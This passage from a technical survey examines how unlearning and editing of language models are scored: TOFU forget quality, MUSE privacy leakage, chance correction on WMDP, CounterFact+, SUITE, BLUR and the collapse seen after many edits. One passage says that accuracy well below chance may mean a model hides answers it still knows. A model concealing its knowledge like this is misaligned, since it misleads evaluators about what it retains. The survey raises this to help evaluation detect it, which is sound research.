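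TOFU's main measure, forget quality, compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the reference model. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a standard check on whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. With the largest forget set, it works like this:

1. Both models give a truth ratio for each of the 400 questions.
2. For each model, the evaluator draws a curve that shows what share of its ratios lie at or below any given value.
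3. The test statistic D is the largest vertical gap between the two curves.
4. The p-value is roughly 2·exp(−2D²·nm/(n + m)), where n and m are the numbers of ratios. With 400 from each model, this is 2·exp(−400D²).

A gap of 0.05 gives a p-value of about 0.7, a gap of 0.10 gives 0.04, and a gap of 0.20 gives 0.0000002. A high p-value is good here because it means the test did not detect a difference between the unlearned model and one that never saw the forget set. It does not prove that the two are the same, and a smaller forget set makes a high value easier to reach. Comparing whole distributions instead of averages prevents questions on which the model forgot too much from cancelling out questions on which it forgot too little.

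Maini and colleagues checked the measure on models whose training history they knew. Comparing reference models trained with different shares of the data left out gave p-values between 0.77 and 0.99 on forget-set questions. The model fine-tuned on all the data had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁹ on the 400 questions, as it should. But the original Llama-2-7B, which had no knowledge of the authors, had a p-value of only 0.003, so it would count as a failed attempt at unlearning under the usual threshold of 0.05.

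This is probably because the reference model was trained on 3,600 questions about other invented authors and picked up their style, while the original model was not. Forget quality therefore measures how closely a model resembles that particular reference model. This suits a privacy request, but it is not a general measure of whether a model lacks the knowledge.

A model that produces nonsense can also get a high forget quality. If it assigns every answer the same low probability, its truth ratios are near 1, which may be close to the reference model's. A model with random weights failed the test, scoring about 10⁻¹⁹, probably because its ratios were too uniform. But when the forget set had 200 questions, some models reached a high forget quality after losing much of their other knowledge. Maini and colleagues therefore report forget quality next to model utility, a combined score on questions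 that the model should still answer. None of their four methods exceeded a forget quality of 0.05 on the 40-question set, but *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* later reported 0.99.

### Forgetting too much

A company that removes a patient's record from a diagnostic model may want to hide that the record was ever there, since its presence would link the patient to a disease. Making the model unable to recite the record is not enough. If the model now assigns the record a much lower probability than the record of someone who was never in the training data, anyone with a copy can tell that the model was trained on it.

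Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, measure this separately from what the model can recite or answer. They use BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, and fine-tune a reference model on the retain set alone. Their three forgetting scores are:

- Verbatim memory = the ROUGE overlap between a passage from the forget set and the model's continuation of its opening words.
- Knowledge memory = the average ROUGE overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers, on questions that GPT-4 wrote from the forget set.
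- Privacy leakage = (AUC of the unlearned model − AUC of the reference model) / AUC of the reference model.

The AUC comes from a membership test, which uses the probability a model assigns to a text's least likely words to judge whether the text was in its training data. In MUSE, the AUC is the chance that a passage from the forget set gets a lower probability on this test than a comparable passage the model was not trained on. A value of 0.5 means the test cannot separate them. On the news articles, the reference model had an AUC of 0.47, while the original model's was near 0 because the forget-set passages almost always got the higher probability. Negative leakage therefore means too little forgetting, and positive leakage means too much.

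These are some of the news results, in percent:

| Model | Verbatim memory | Knowledge memory | Privacy leakage | Knowledge of retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Reference model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + training on the retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO + penalty for changes on the retain set | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |
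| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 109.6 | 28.3 |

(Who's Harry Potter is a method that trains a second model heavily on the forget set and steers away from whatever that model predicts.)

The reference model scores 33.1 on questions about articles it never read, so 33.1 is the target, and a lower score is no improvement. Gradient ascent with training on the retain set comes close, at 31.0. Judged by its answers, this model has forgotten the articles about as well as possible, but its leakage of 108.1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. This means that in about 98% of pairs, the removed article now looks less familiar to the model than one it has never seen. The membership test can therefore still identify the removed articles almost as reliably as before unlearning, with the sign reversed.

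Lee and colleagues label the Who's Harry Potter result in this table as under-unlearning, but its leakage of 109.6 means over-forgetting under their own sign rule. Leakage can also be low because the model is ruined. After plain gradient ascent, the model can no longer answer anything, yet its leakage of 5.2 almost meets their criterion of at most 5 in either direction. Such a model assigns low probability to all text, so its probabilities don't reveal which articles it was trained on.

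Over-forgetting matters less when the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge. A developer doesn't need to hide that a model was trained on virology texts, and may be happy for it to have less of this knowledge than a reference model. The score still needs a floor, because even a model with no knowledge gets some answers right by guessing.

### Correcting for guesses

WMDP's questions have four options, so the floor is 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. Li and colleagues asked about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge so that they could publish the test without the most dangerous material. The model unlearns from a collection of papers on the subject and never trains on the questions, so the score tests whether it has lost knowledge of the subject. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses this method, measuring forgetting by accuracy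 on the biology and cybersecurity questions, with MMLU as the control.

Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks one of the four options at random on the rest. Its accuracy A is then

A = k + (1 − k)/4,

and solving for k gives

k = (A − 0.25) / 0.75.

If a model's accuracy falls from 64% to 30%, it has lost 34 of 64 points, or 53% of its raw accuracy. By the formula, the share of questions it can answer without guessing has fallen from 52% to 6.7%, a loss of 87%. A reader who saw only the raw figure would think that about half the knowledge was left.

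The forget rate, which tracks individual questions, lies between the two. If the model's guesses before and after are independent, it answers 21% of all questions correctly both times, which gives a forget rate of 1 − 21/64, or 67%. On four-option questions, a model that had forgotten everything would still get a quarter of its earlier correct answers right by guessing, so the forget rate cannot be expected to exceed 75%.

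In Li and colleagues' biosecurity result, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, a relative loss of 55%, or 89% after correcting for chance. The same correction applies to four-option control questions. MMLU accuracy also fell by 1.5 points, a relative loss of 2.6% before correction and 4.5% after.

Both corrected figures use the formula (before − after) / (before − floor), and a reference model's score can also serve as the floor. On the MUSE news questions, knowledge memory fell 23%, from 63.9 to 49.0, under NPO with its penalty. The reference model, which had never read the articles, scores 33.1, so the method covered 48% of the distance to that score.

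The guessing formula assumes that the model either knows an answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question will get about 50% right without being sure of any answer, and its corrected score under the formula will be about 33%. Clues in the wording of the options can also raise a model's accuracy above 25% without any knowledge of the subject.

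A score well below chance is a warning sign that the model may have learned to hide the answers rather than forget them. If an unlearned model gets 5% right, the formula gives −27%, which cannot be a share of known answers. A model without the knowledge would pick the right option about a quarter of the time by chance, so avoiding it this consistently suggests that the model can still recognise it. A user could rule out the model's choice and guess among the other three options, for an accuracy of 32%. If the model always gave the right option the lowest probability, the user could recover every answer by picking the option it ranked last. However, a damaged model may also score below 25% because it chooses the same letter every time and that letter is seldom correct. This has to be ruled out before concluding that the model is hiding answers.

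### Real people

RWKU (Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on 200 public figures whom models know about from their original training, as they would in a real unlearning request. The benchmark supplies neither the original texts to forget nor a retain set, so the researcher starts from a name and has the model write down what it knows about the person. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark contains 11,200 questions.

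RWKU scores forgetting by ROUGE-L recall of the old answers on fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and adversarial prompts, which are designed to elicit the answer indirectly. Kim and colleagues used it to test Llama-2-7B-chat on unlearning ten of the people, one at a time. Before unlearning, the average scores were 0.48 on blanks, 0.52 on direct questions and 0.62 on adversarial prompts. NPO lowered them to 0.09, 0.08 and 0.15, so the score on adversarial prompts was nearly twice the score on direct questions. Training the model to refuse had almost no effect, with a score of 0.53 on direct questions.

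RWKU has no reference model, because making one would mean repeating the original training without any text about the person. Without one, readers can't tell whether a score of 0.08 is about what a model that never learned about the person would get, or well below it. TOFU and MUSE do have reference models, but making them is practical only when the knowledge to be removed came from recent fine-tuning.

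### Targets the model never knew

A person who asks a company to delete their data doesn't know which details the model has memorised, so the request may leave out some memorised facts and include others that the model never learned. Kim and colleagues reproduced both mistakes with TOFU. For each of 20 authors, they took 15 questions, trained Llama-2-7B-chat on the answers to ten and withheld the other five. They also trained it on everything about the remaining 180 authors.

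They then applied gradient ascent to five of the ten known facts per author and, in a separate run, to the same five plus the five unknown facts. The table gives the average answer probability after 60 steps. Each average started above 0.99.

| Questions | Forget set of known facts | Forget set of known and unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts in the forget set | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Known facts about the same authors, left out of the forget set | 0.62 | 0.38 |
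| Facts about other authors | 0.66 | 0.41 |

Adding the unknown facts hardly improved forgetting but did much more damage to what the model should have kept. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of an answer whether or not the model has learned it. If the model hasn't learned the answer, there is nothing specific to remove, so gradient ascent weakens abilities that the model also uses for other questions.

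The middle row shows the effect of leaving some facts about an author out of the forget set. Those facts faded only about as much as facts about strangers, so the forgetting did not spread from one fact about a person to others. Even a forget rate of 100% on the requested facts would not mean that the model has forgotten the person.

When the original data is unavailable, researchers must construct the forget set themselves. Kim and colleagues compared three ways of doing so for the same 20 authors. In the simplest, a language model freely recalls questions and answers about the author. The second follows the RWKU procedure. The third, their own method CONFS, has the target model list what it remembers, splits the list into single facts and drops those that the model doesn't repeat consistently. Precision is the share of facts in the constructed set that were in the training data, and recall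 is the share of the training facts that the set recovers. The last column gives the rise in the model's loss on retained questions after unlearning, which started at 0.45.

| Forget set | Questions | Precision | Recall | Rise in loss on retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free recall | 392 | 0.094 | 0.177 | 3.53 |
| RWKU procedure | 4,000 | 0.258 | 0.158 | 0.31 |
| CONFS | 300 | 0.430 | 0.378 | 0.11 |

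Although it was the largest, the set of 4,000 questions recovered fewer of the true facts than either of the smaller sets. Damage increased with the proportion of facts that the model had never learned, which was 91% for free recall, 68% for the RWKU procedure and 54% for CONFS.

These proportions are probably somewhat too high for CONFS, because the judging model accepted a match only if one question covered a whole training answer. For example, an author's birth in "Dhaka, Bangladesh" counted as missing when separate CONFS questions covered the city and the country. Even so, about half of the best set may have consisted of facts the model hadn't learned.

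Targets the model didn't know before unlearning also keep target accuracy low, even when the model has forgotten nothing. The forget rate avoids this error, but it cannot undo the damage done by training on those targets.

### Popular and rare facts

A model may have learned some facts more strongly than others. Borisiuk and colleagues built the UNLamb benchmark from 11,600 questions about Wikidata facts, ranked by the monthly Wikipedia page views of their subjects. The unmodified 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a ROUGE-L recall of 0.54 on the most popular 15% of facts and 0.05 on the rarest 15%. It had learned so few of the rare facts that there would have been little to unlearn. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned each model on all the facts, after which the Llama model scored at least 0.97 on both groups.

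They then had each model unlearn either the rarest or the most popular 10%, with the same settings. The table shows how much of its starting ROUGE score each model lost. Gradient difference is gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, rare | Llama-3.1-8B, popular | Gemma 7B, rare | Gemma 7B, popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 35% | 81% | 46% | 6% |
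| Gradient difference | 12% | 0% | 30% | 3% |
| NPO | 21% | 59% | 30% | 5% |
| RMU | 25% | 12% | 30% | 19% |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts are harder to remove than rare ones. The Gemma results support this for all four methods, although before unlearning Gemma had learned the rare facts only half as well as the popular ones (0.46 against 0.91). On the Llama model, the pattern holds for gradient difference and RMU, but gradient ascent and NPO removed more of the popular facts than of the rare ones.

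That removal was not clean, however. When gradient ascent targeted popular facts, the Llama model's score on retained questions fell from 0.99 to 0.41, compared with 0.87 when it targeted rare ones. In one of the paper's examples, a model names "LaBaguette" as the capital of France, which counts as a success under the forget rate because the answer is no longer "Paris". In both models, it was harder to remove popular facts without either failing or doing wide damage. The evidence comes from a single random seed and one group of settings per comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It is still a good reason to report popular and rare targets separately, because a forget rate measured on rare facts may not carry over to popular ones.

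### Refusal as the new answer

Unlearning is a kind of editing if the new answer is a refusal. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares editing methods with unlearning methods on this task. In one test, Llama-2-7B-chat had to forget the answers to 40 general-knowledge questions that it could answer from its original training. The score is ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the old answer's words that appear in the model's reply. Before any change, the model scored 0.82 on these questions.

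| Method | Kind | Forget set (lower is better) | Retain set (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | unlearning | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | unlearning | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| DPO towards "I don't know" | unlearning | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| ROME | editing | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| GRACE | editing | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| WISE | editing | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | editing | 0.08 | 0.69 |

(DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains the model to prefer one answer to another.)

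AlphaEdit and WISE beat all the unlearning methods here. On reworded questions, AlphaEdit's forget score rose only from 0.08 to 0.14, while WISE's rose from 0.28 to 0.46. But with Mistral-7B, WISE removed most of the answers it should have kept, along with the targets. And on invented contracts that Llama-2 had learned through fine-tuning, AlphaEdit scored only 0.25 on the retain set. DPO scored 0.86 there and still lowered the forget score from 1.00 to 0.18.

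ROME ruined the model because it doesn't work well for many edits in a row. When the new answer is a refusal, it can be the same for every question, so the researchers reduced the number of edits by joining five questions into one prompt and making a single edit for all five. On 80 target questions, ROME then did almost as well as AlphaEdit.

In this experiment the same questions could yield both a forget rate and a target accuracy, which is the share of questions that get the new answer the edit specified, here a refusal. Suppose a model answered 100 questions correctly before the edit, and now gives the old answer to 10, refuses 60 and responds to 30 with nonsense. The forget rate is 90% and the target accuracy is 60%. Li, Wang and colleagues label their forget-set column "reliability", which in the editing literature means giving the new answer, but the column measures overlap with the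 old answer. It therefore cannot distinguish refusals from nonsense, and AlphaEdit did replace some answers with odd tokens such as clock times.

To address this, they had the model write a refusal tailored to each question before the edit, and asked 20 people to rate the replies. With these refusals, AlphaEdit and WISE both produced replies that fitted the questions better. AlphaEdit's replies were also rated more trustworthy, while WISE's were rated slightly less trustworthy than before but still the highest.

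## Control questions and how retention is scored

Control questions could test anything the model knows outside the targets of an edit or unlearning request. Researchers can test only a small sample of that knowledge, and their choice of sample often determines whether a change looks harmless. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) used gradient difference to make a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model unlearn four topics in turn. Its accuracy on MMLU barely changed, from 65.3% to 65.6%, but its accuracy on the controls closest to the forgotten topics fell from 38.7% to 12.0%.

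### Controls at five distances

SUITE, a test built by Peleg and colleagues, ranks the control questions for each forgotten topic in 16 tiers, from other facts about the same subject to distantly related topics, and adds general knowledge questions. One of the forgotten topics is the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster.

| Distance from the target | Example for the Challenger disaster | Damage it can reveal | Damage it can miss |
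|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject | the year of Challenger's first flight | loss of the whole shuttle along with the disaster | spread to other subjects |
| Similar subject | a fact about the shuttle Columbia | confusion of the target with things like it | loss of other facts about Challenger |
| Same subject area | another space mission | fading of a whole field | narrow damage around the target |
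| Unrelated fact | the year of Julius Caesar's assassination | widespread loss of facts | anything confined to space flight |
| General test | MMLU | loss of broad knowledge, or of the ability to answer at all | anything confined to a few subjects |

MMLU covers dozens of academic subjects, so a model could lose everything it knew about one shuttle and keep almost the same score. Control questions close to the forgotten topic can miss broader damage, since a model can still answer them after losing its ability to do arithmetic.

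A control can also resemble the target in form or wording but be unrelated to it. SUITE includes a question about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, which copies the form of a target question about the seconds between liftoff and break-up. Another question is about the depth of the Challenger Deep, a part of the ocean floor. These questions detect whether a model has learned to avoid a sentence pattern or a word instead of a fact. After unlearning with RMU, for example, the model responded to every capitalized "Challenger" but not to lower-case "challenger".

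Control questions close to the unlearned topic are harder to write, because the right response may be disputed. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) imagine asking a model that has unlearned bioweapons whether Botox is suitable for treating migraines. The question is medical, but botulinum toxin can also be used as a weapon, so it is unclear whether a good model should answer. A test set needs a rule for such cases before anyone counts a failure to answer as damage.

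### The neighbourhood score and CounterFact+

An unedited GPT-2 XL got 24.2% of zsRE's unrelated facts right, and it scored between 23.2% and 24.9% after editing with each of the seven methods that Meng and colleagues compared. They concluded that the score is insensitive to damage, because its prompts come from a huge range of facts while an edit is most likely to affect answers about related subjects.

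CounterFact takes its control prompts from other subjects that have the same original answer as the edited subject. For example, one edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, and one of its controls tests the native language of the philosopher Montesquieu, which should stay French. Each edit has about ten of these prompts.

- Neighbourhood score = the share of neighbouring prompts for which P(old answer) > P(new answer) in the edited model.

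The old answer is still correct for the neighbours. Fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 XL's score on zsRE's controls by only one point, but it lowered the neighbourhood score from 78.1% to 40.4%. ROME left the neighbourhood score at 75.4%. The damage also appears in generated text. After a MEND edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model's output also described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in medicine.

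The neighbourhood score, like the efficacy score, compares only two answers, so a model that now gives Montesquieu's language as German can still pass. The score's prompts also never mention the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) showed why this matters in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*. They used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Mentioning the Louvre also made related words such as "Vatican" more likely. They call such side effects "loud facts".

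Their test, CounterFact+, puts the edited fact in front of each control. The sentence "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" now comes before the prompt about Montesquieu. These are the neighbourhood scores for GPT-J, in percent, with one edit at a time:

| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 79 | 33 |
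| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited model's score also drops, by 20 points, so part of the drop comes from the prompt. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suspect recency bias, a tendency to repeat what the prompt has just mentioned. A fair test therefore compares each edited model with the unedited one on the same prompts. ROME scores 4 points below the unedited model on CounterFact and 30 below it on CounterFact+. For MEMIT, the gaps are 1 and 23 points.

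The best method changes too, from MEMIT to constrained fine-tuning. But edits made by constrained fine-tuning often fail when the prompt is reworded. In Meng and colleagues' experiments on GPT-J, it passed 47.9% of reworded prompts, compared with 99.1% for ROME. A method that changes little beyond the exact wording of the edit has less opportunity to do damage.

CounterFact+ is a hard test but a realistic one, because a conversation about an edited subject will often mention the new fact before turning to something else.

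### Comparing the model before and after the edit

Both zsRE's accuracy and the neighbourhood score rely on an answer from the dataset, which may not be the answer the model gave before the edit. In Liu, Xu and colleagues' study of locality, the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with the reference answers on only 33% of the zsRE controls and 51% of the CounterFact controls, so an edit could not make it lose a correct answer on the rest.

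The usual score on CounterFact barely reflects this. Like the neighbourhood score, this contrast score, which Liu and colleagues call C-accuracy, compares the probabilities of the old and new answers. It was 97.6% on controls where the unedited model agreed with the reference, and still 81.2% where the model disagreed.

They then tested whether the usual scores respond when an edit disturbs a model more. MEMIT chooses its weight change Δ by minimising

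Σ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σ‖Δkⱼ‖².

Here W is the original weight matrix, kᵢ is the internal input for a fact to be edited, and mᵢ is the output that would produce the new answer. The inputs kⱼ represent other knowledge, so a larger λ protects that knowledge more. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch at each of five values of λ. All figures except the KL divergence are percentages.

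| λ | Contrast score | Exact match with reference | Top word unchanged | Top-10 overlap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 21.3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 22.2 | 95.4 | 93.7 | 0.015 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 23.8 | 86.5 | 83.2 | 0.127 |
| 15,000 (usual value) | 87.7 | 23.4 | 76.8 | 73.8 | 0.431 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 23.1 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 0.539 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 23.0 | 74.1 | 70.8 | 0.552 |

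After 2,000 edits, the model's most probable next word changed on about 23% of the control queries. The contrast score understates this change, falling by only 1.6 points at the usual setting. The share of exact matches rose, which could not happen if the model had simply retained its earlier answers.

The last three columns are the replacements that Liu and colleagues propose. They compare the probabilities of the next word, at the end of the control query, before the edit (P) and after it (P*):

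- KL divergence = Σ P(w) · log(P(w) / P*(w)), summed over every word w in the vocabulary. Zero means no change, and there is no upper limit.
- Top-k overlap = |S ∩ S*| / k, where S and S* are the sets of the k most probable words before and after the edit. With k = 1, its average is the share of queries on which the top word stayed the same.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had already used the same KL formula on CounterFact+, where MEMIT's divergence on GPT-J was about 11 times as high as on CounterFact. Neither measure needs a reference answer, so both also work on questions the model gets wrong.

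But the distribution can change without the model losing the fact. For example, a model may switch from beginning its answer with "Massachusetts" to beginning it with "MIT", which names the same school. The zsRE results suggest that such changes are common. At the usual λ, the top word changed on 56% of the zsRE controls, while exact matches with the reference rose from 0.2% to 5.2%. Training on thousands of short answers probably made the model reply more often with just a name instead of a sentence.

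Top-k overlap can also miss a real change. If the probability of "French" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and all other words gain in proportion, the ranking stays the same and the overlap is 100% for every k, but the KL divergence is 0.23. Because both measures use only the first word of the reply, neither can detect an answer that starts as before and ends differently. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

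The main evidence for the new measures is that they follow λ closely. Across the table, the share of unchanged top words spans 26 points, ten times the range of the contrast score. But λ directly limits how much an edit disturbs the model's internal states, so a measure of disturbance should follow it whether or not any facts are lost. The contrast score also responded more on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, falling steadily from 85.8% to 68.5% as protection weakened.

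The new measures still show differences between editors that the old scores don't. On CounterFact, MEMIT and AlphaEdit have similar contrast scores, 87.7% and 87.2%, but MEMIT changed the top word on 23% of controls and AlphaEdit on 29%. On zsRE, an editor called AdaEdit had the best teacher-forced control accuracy of ten methods, 48.0%, but kept the same top word on only 13.8% of controls. The unedited model's accuracy was 38.6%, and a control score that rises after an edit suggests that the score measures something besides retention.

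WISE changed the top word on only 2.3% of the CounterFact controls, but just 18.0% of its edits succeeded, so it had done little that could cause damage.

Given these limits, KL divergence and top-k overlap are most useful for finding the control questions on which the model's output distribution changed. The model can then answer those questions in free text, and a judge can compare the meaning of its answers before and after the edit.

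### How close controls change the verdict on unlearning

BLUR, Hu and colleagues' benchmark, applies an idea similar to CounterFact+'s to unlearning. It puts a target question and a control question in the same prompt, for instance one about Harry Potter and one about a different fantasy series. The unlearned model should still answer the control question. The score is the ROUGE-L overlap between its response and the original model's answer to the control question alone.

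| Material to forget | Method | Control question alone | Control with a target question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Harry Potter | NPO | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| WMDP | Gradient ascent | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | NPO | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| RWKU | Gradient ascent | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| RWKU | NPO | 0.19 | 0.05 |

In one example, an unlearned model gave a garbled but recognisable version of Euler's theorem when asked only about the theorem. When the prompt also included a question about norovirus, the model's response contained no trace of the theorem.

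The comparison lacks a score for the original model on the combined prompts, so it is uncertain how much of the drop comes from unlearning. That score would also be below 1, since a model words its answer differently when the prompt contains two questions. In the norovirus example, the original model stated Euler's theorem in different words. CounterFact+ reports a baseline for the unedited model, and changing the prompt alone lowered unedited GPT-2 XL's score by a third.

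A second BLUR test, which has a cleaner baseline, takes MMLU questions and replaces one wrong option with a term from the forget set, so an algebra question might offer the name of a viral protein as an answer. Accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7% after RMU, but changed by less than a point after gradient ascent or NPO. On ordinary MMLU, RMU had scored higher than both. This fits the finding that RMU reacts to the word "Challenger" in any context. A general test without such words would not detect this reaction.

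Peleg and colleagues compared SUITE with an older kind of test modeled on LKF, a benchmark of lesser-known historical facts. LKF asks direct questions about the targets and takes its controls from the training data. The researchers used LKF-style data to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct unlearn the Challenger disaster, then scored each resulting model on both tests. Their own method, JensUn++, trains the model to refuse. All figures are percentages.

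| Method | Older test: targets still known | Older test: controls | SUITE: targets still known | SUITE: same subject | SUITE: similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0 | 27.7 | 100.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 44.9 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 13.6 |
| NPO | 16.0 | 76.5 | 96.0 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| RMU | 4.0 | 26.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 37.6 |
| JensUn++ | 0.0 | 24.1 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 |

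On the older test, every method appears to make the model forget the disaster without losing the controls. SUITE counts a target as known if the model correctly answers any form of the question, including reversed questions that give the fact and ask for the event. By this count, however, the RMU model had forgotten none of the targets, and it could no longer answer any control question about the shuttle itself.

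All the methods, including JensUn++, scored lower on same-subject controls after unlearning. The older training data contained no facts about the shuttle apart from the disaster, so the methods weren't trained to keep any. When Peleg and colleagues retrained with SUITE's closer controls, gradient difference's score on all held-out controls combined rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% for the unmodified model, so part of the method's apparent weakness came from a gap in its training data.

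### Testing on the training controls

NPO's score of 76.5% on the older test cannot be retention, because the unmodified model answered only 27.7% of the same questions correctly. The test reused control questions whose answers the model had been trained on during unlearning, a step many unlearning methods include to limit the damage. On new questions at about the same distance from the target, the model's accuracy fell from 36.0% to 20.8% after unlearning.

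This leak from training into testing turned a loss of 15 points into an apparent gain of 49. Gradient difference shows the same reversal. RMU and JensUn++ gained nothing on their training controls, probably because they train the model to stay close to its original behaviour and do not teach it the reference answers. Even for these methods, a score on the training controls shows only that protection worked on the questions used to train it.

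SUITE trains on half the questions in its eleven closest tiers and tests on the other half. It uses the five most distant tiers only for testing, which shows whether protection extends to topics the training never covered.

### Counting only the answers that were right before

A held-out question that the model already gets wrong can show a gain after the change, but not a loss. The unmodified Llama model got 64% of SUITE's held-out questions on similar subjects wrong. Retention excludes that 64% because it counts only controls that the model answered correctly before the change.

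von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues (2026), in *IWIBench*, apply this rule to a new kind of editing, in which one language model edits the weights of another directly. The editing model may read and write the weights of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and try out prompts on it. Its tasks include updating a fact and giving a word a new meaning. Each of the 30 test cases has 64 general controls on arithmetic, facts and exact copying. Nearby controls cover such things as other facts about the edited subject. Override controls give an instruction that should take precedence over the edit, such as a request for prose after an edit that makes the model write in a data format.

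Before editing, Gemma answered 2,288 controls correctly across the 30 cases. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the editor at medium reasoning effort, 2,222 of these answers stayed correct (97.1% retention), and the number of correct target responses rose from 104 to 284 out of 551. With GLM 5.3, all 2,288 stayed correct, but correct target responses fell to 85. IWIBench multiplies the gain on the targets by retention, so GLM 5.3 scores 0.0135 despite perfect retention.

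The pooled figure can still hide local damage, because 1,920 of the controls in the full set are general. If 1,900 of the 2,288 were general, an editor could lose a quarter of the others and still score 95.8% on retention. For this reason, von Csefalvay and colleagues also report accuracy on the nearby and override controls separately.

### Damage that builds up over many edits

One edit may do too little damage for a general test to detect, but the damage from many edits to the same model adds up. In 2024, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* tracked GPT-2 XL and GPT-J through up to 1,000 successive CounterFact edits. With ROME, almost every new edit succeeded until a sudden collapse, which came after as few as 100 edits in some runs. The neighbourhood score and performance on four short language tasks from the GLUE benchmark had been falling steadily long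 before that, so these controls revealed the damage earlier than target accuracy did.

A single edit caused the collapse. Such "disabling edits" moved the edited layer's weights about 400 times as far from their original values as normal edits did. Afterwards, the model lost its earlier edits and could no longer do the language tasks. Testing only at the end of a series would reveal the collapse, but not whether one bad edit or hundreds of slightly harmful ones caused it.

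Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, measured general ability on a wider range of tests. These are the MMLU scores of Llama-2-7B, in percent, after successive edits:

| Method | 0 edits | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 45.9 | 44.2 | 27.0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| MEMIT | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.7 | 44.3 | 0 | 0 |
| PMET | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.6 | 45.7 |
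| MEND | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 45.8 | 45.7 |

(PMET is a variant of MEMIT.)

Guessing would give 25% on MMLU, so a score of zero means the model has stopped giving usable answers. After 10,000 edits, the tested models produced only empty or random text.

PMET's good result did not carry over to Mistral-7B, which scored zero after 20 edits. MEND's stable score doesn't show that its edits lasted. On GPT-J, *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* found that MEND lost its earlier edits almost at once and that performance on the language tasks also dropped suddenly.

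Measured retention also depends on the choice of general test. After 100 MEMIT edits, Llama-2-7B had lost only 3% of its MMLU score, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had fallen by almost a third, from 14.4% to 9.9%. This suggests that tasks with several steps, where one mistake is enough to spoil the answer, can suffer first. Li, Liu and colleagues, however, conclude that editing harms different abilities about equally.

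Newer editing methods preserve general performance through many more edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that its own method, StableEdit, and two others, UltraEdit and RLEdit, stayed largely stable on five GLUE tasks through 30,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. *EngramEdit* (2026), which stores edits in a separate memory component, kept over 96% of its average score on six tasks after 5,000 edits, though it lost more on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

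AlphaEdit, a common baseline, does less well in long series of edits. In *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026), it kept up at first on tests of language, knowledge, mathematics and programming but fell behind later in a series of 10,000 edits, applied in batches of 100. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) reports a sharper fall over 10,000 CounterFact edits. AlphaEdit and three other methods often dropped to nearly random scores on MMLU and a sentiment test, while the paper's own editor, GEdit, held up. The paper's MMLU scores come from only 200 questions, enough to detect a collapse but not a loss of a few points.

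Longer passages are harder to insert than single facts. *ManiEdit* (2026) made 500 long-passage edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and MMLU accuracy fell from 70.4% to 64.9%. That 5.5-point loss is 12% of the model's original accuracy above chance. With two older methods, MMLU accuracy was below 10% by the 100th edit.

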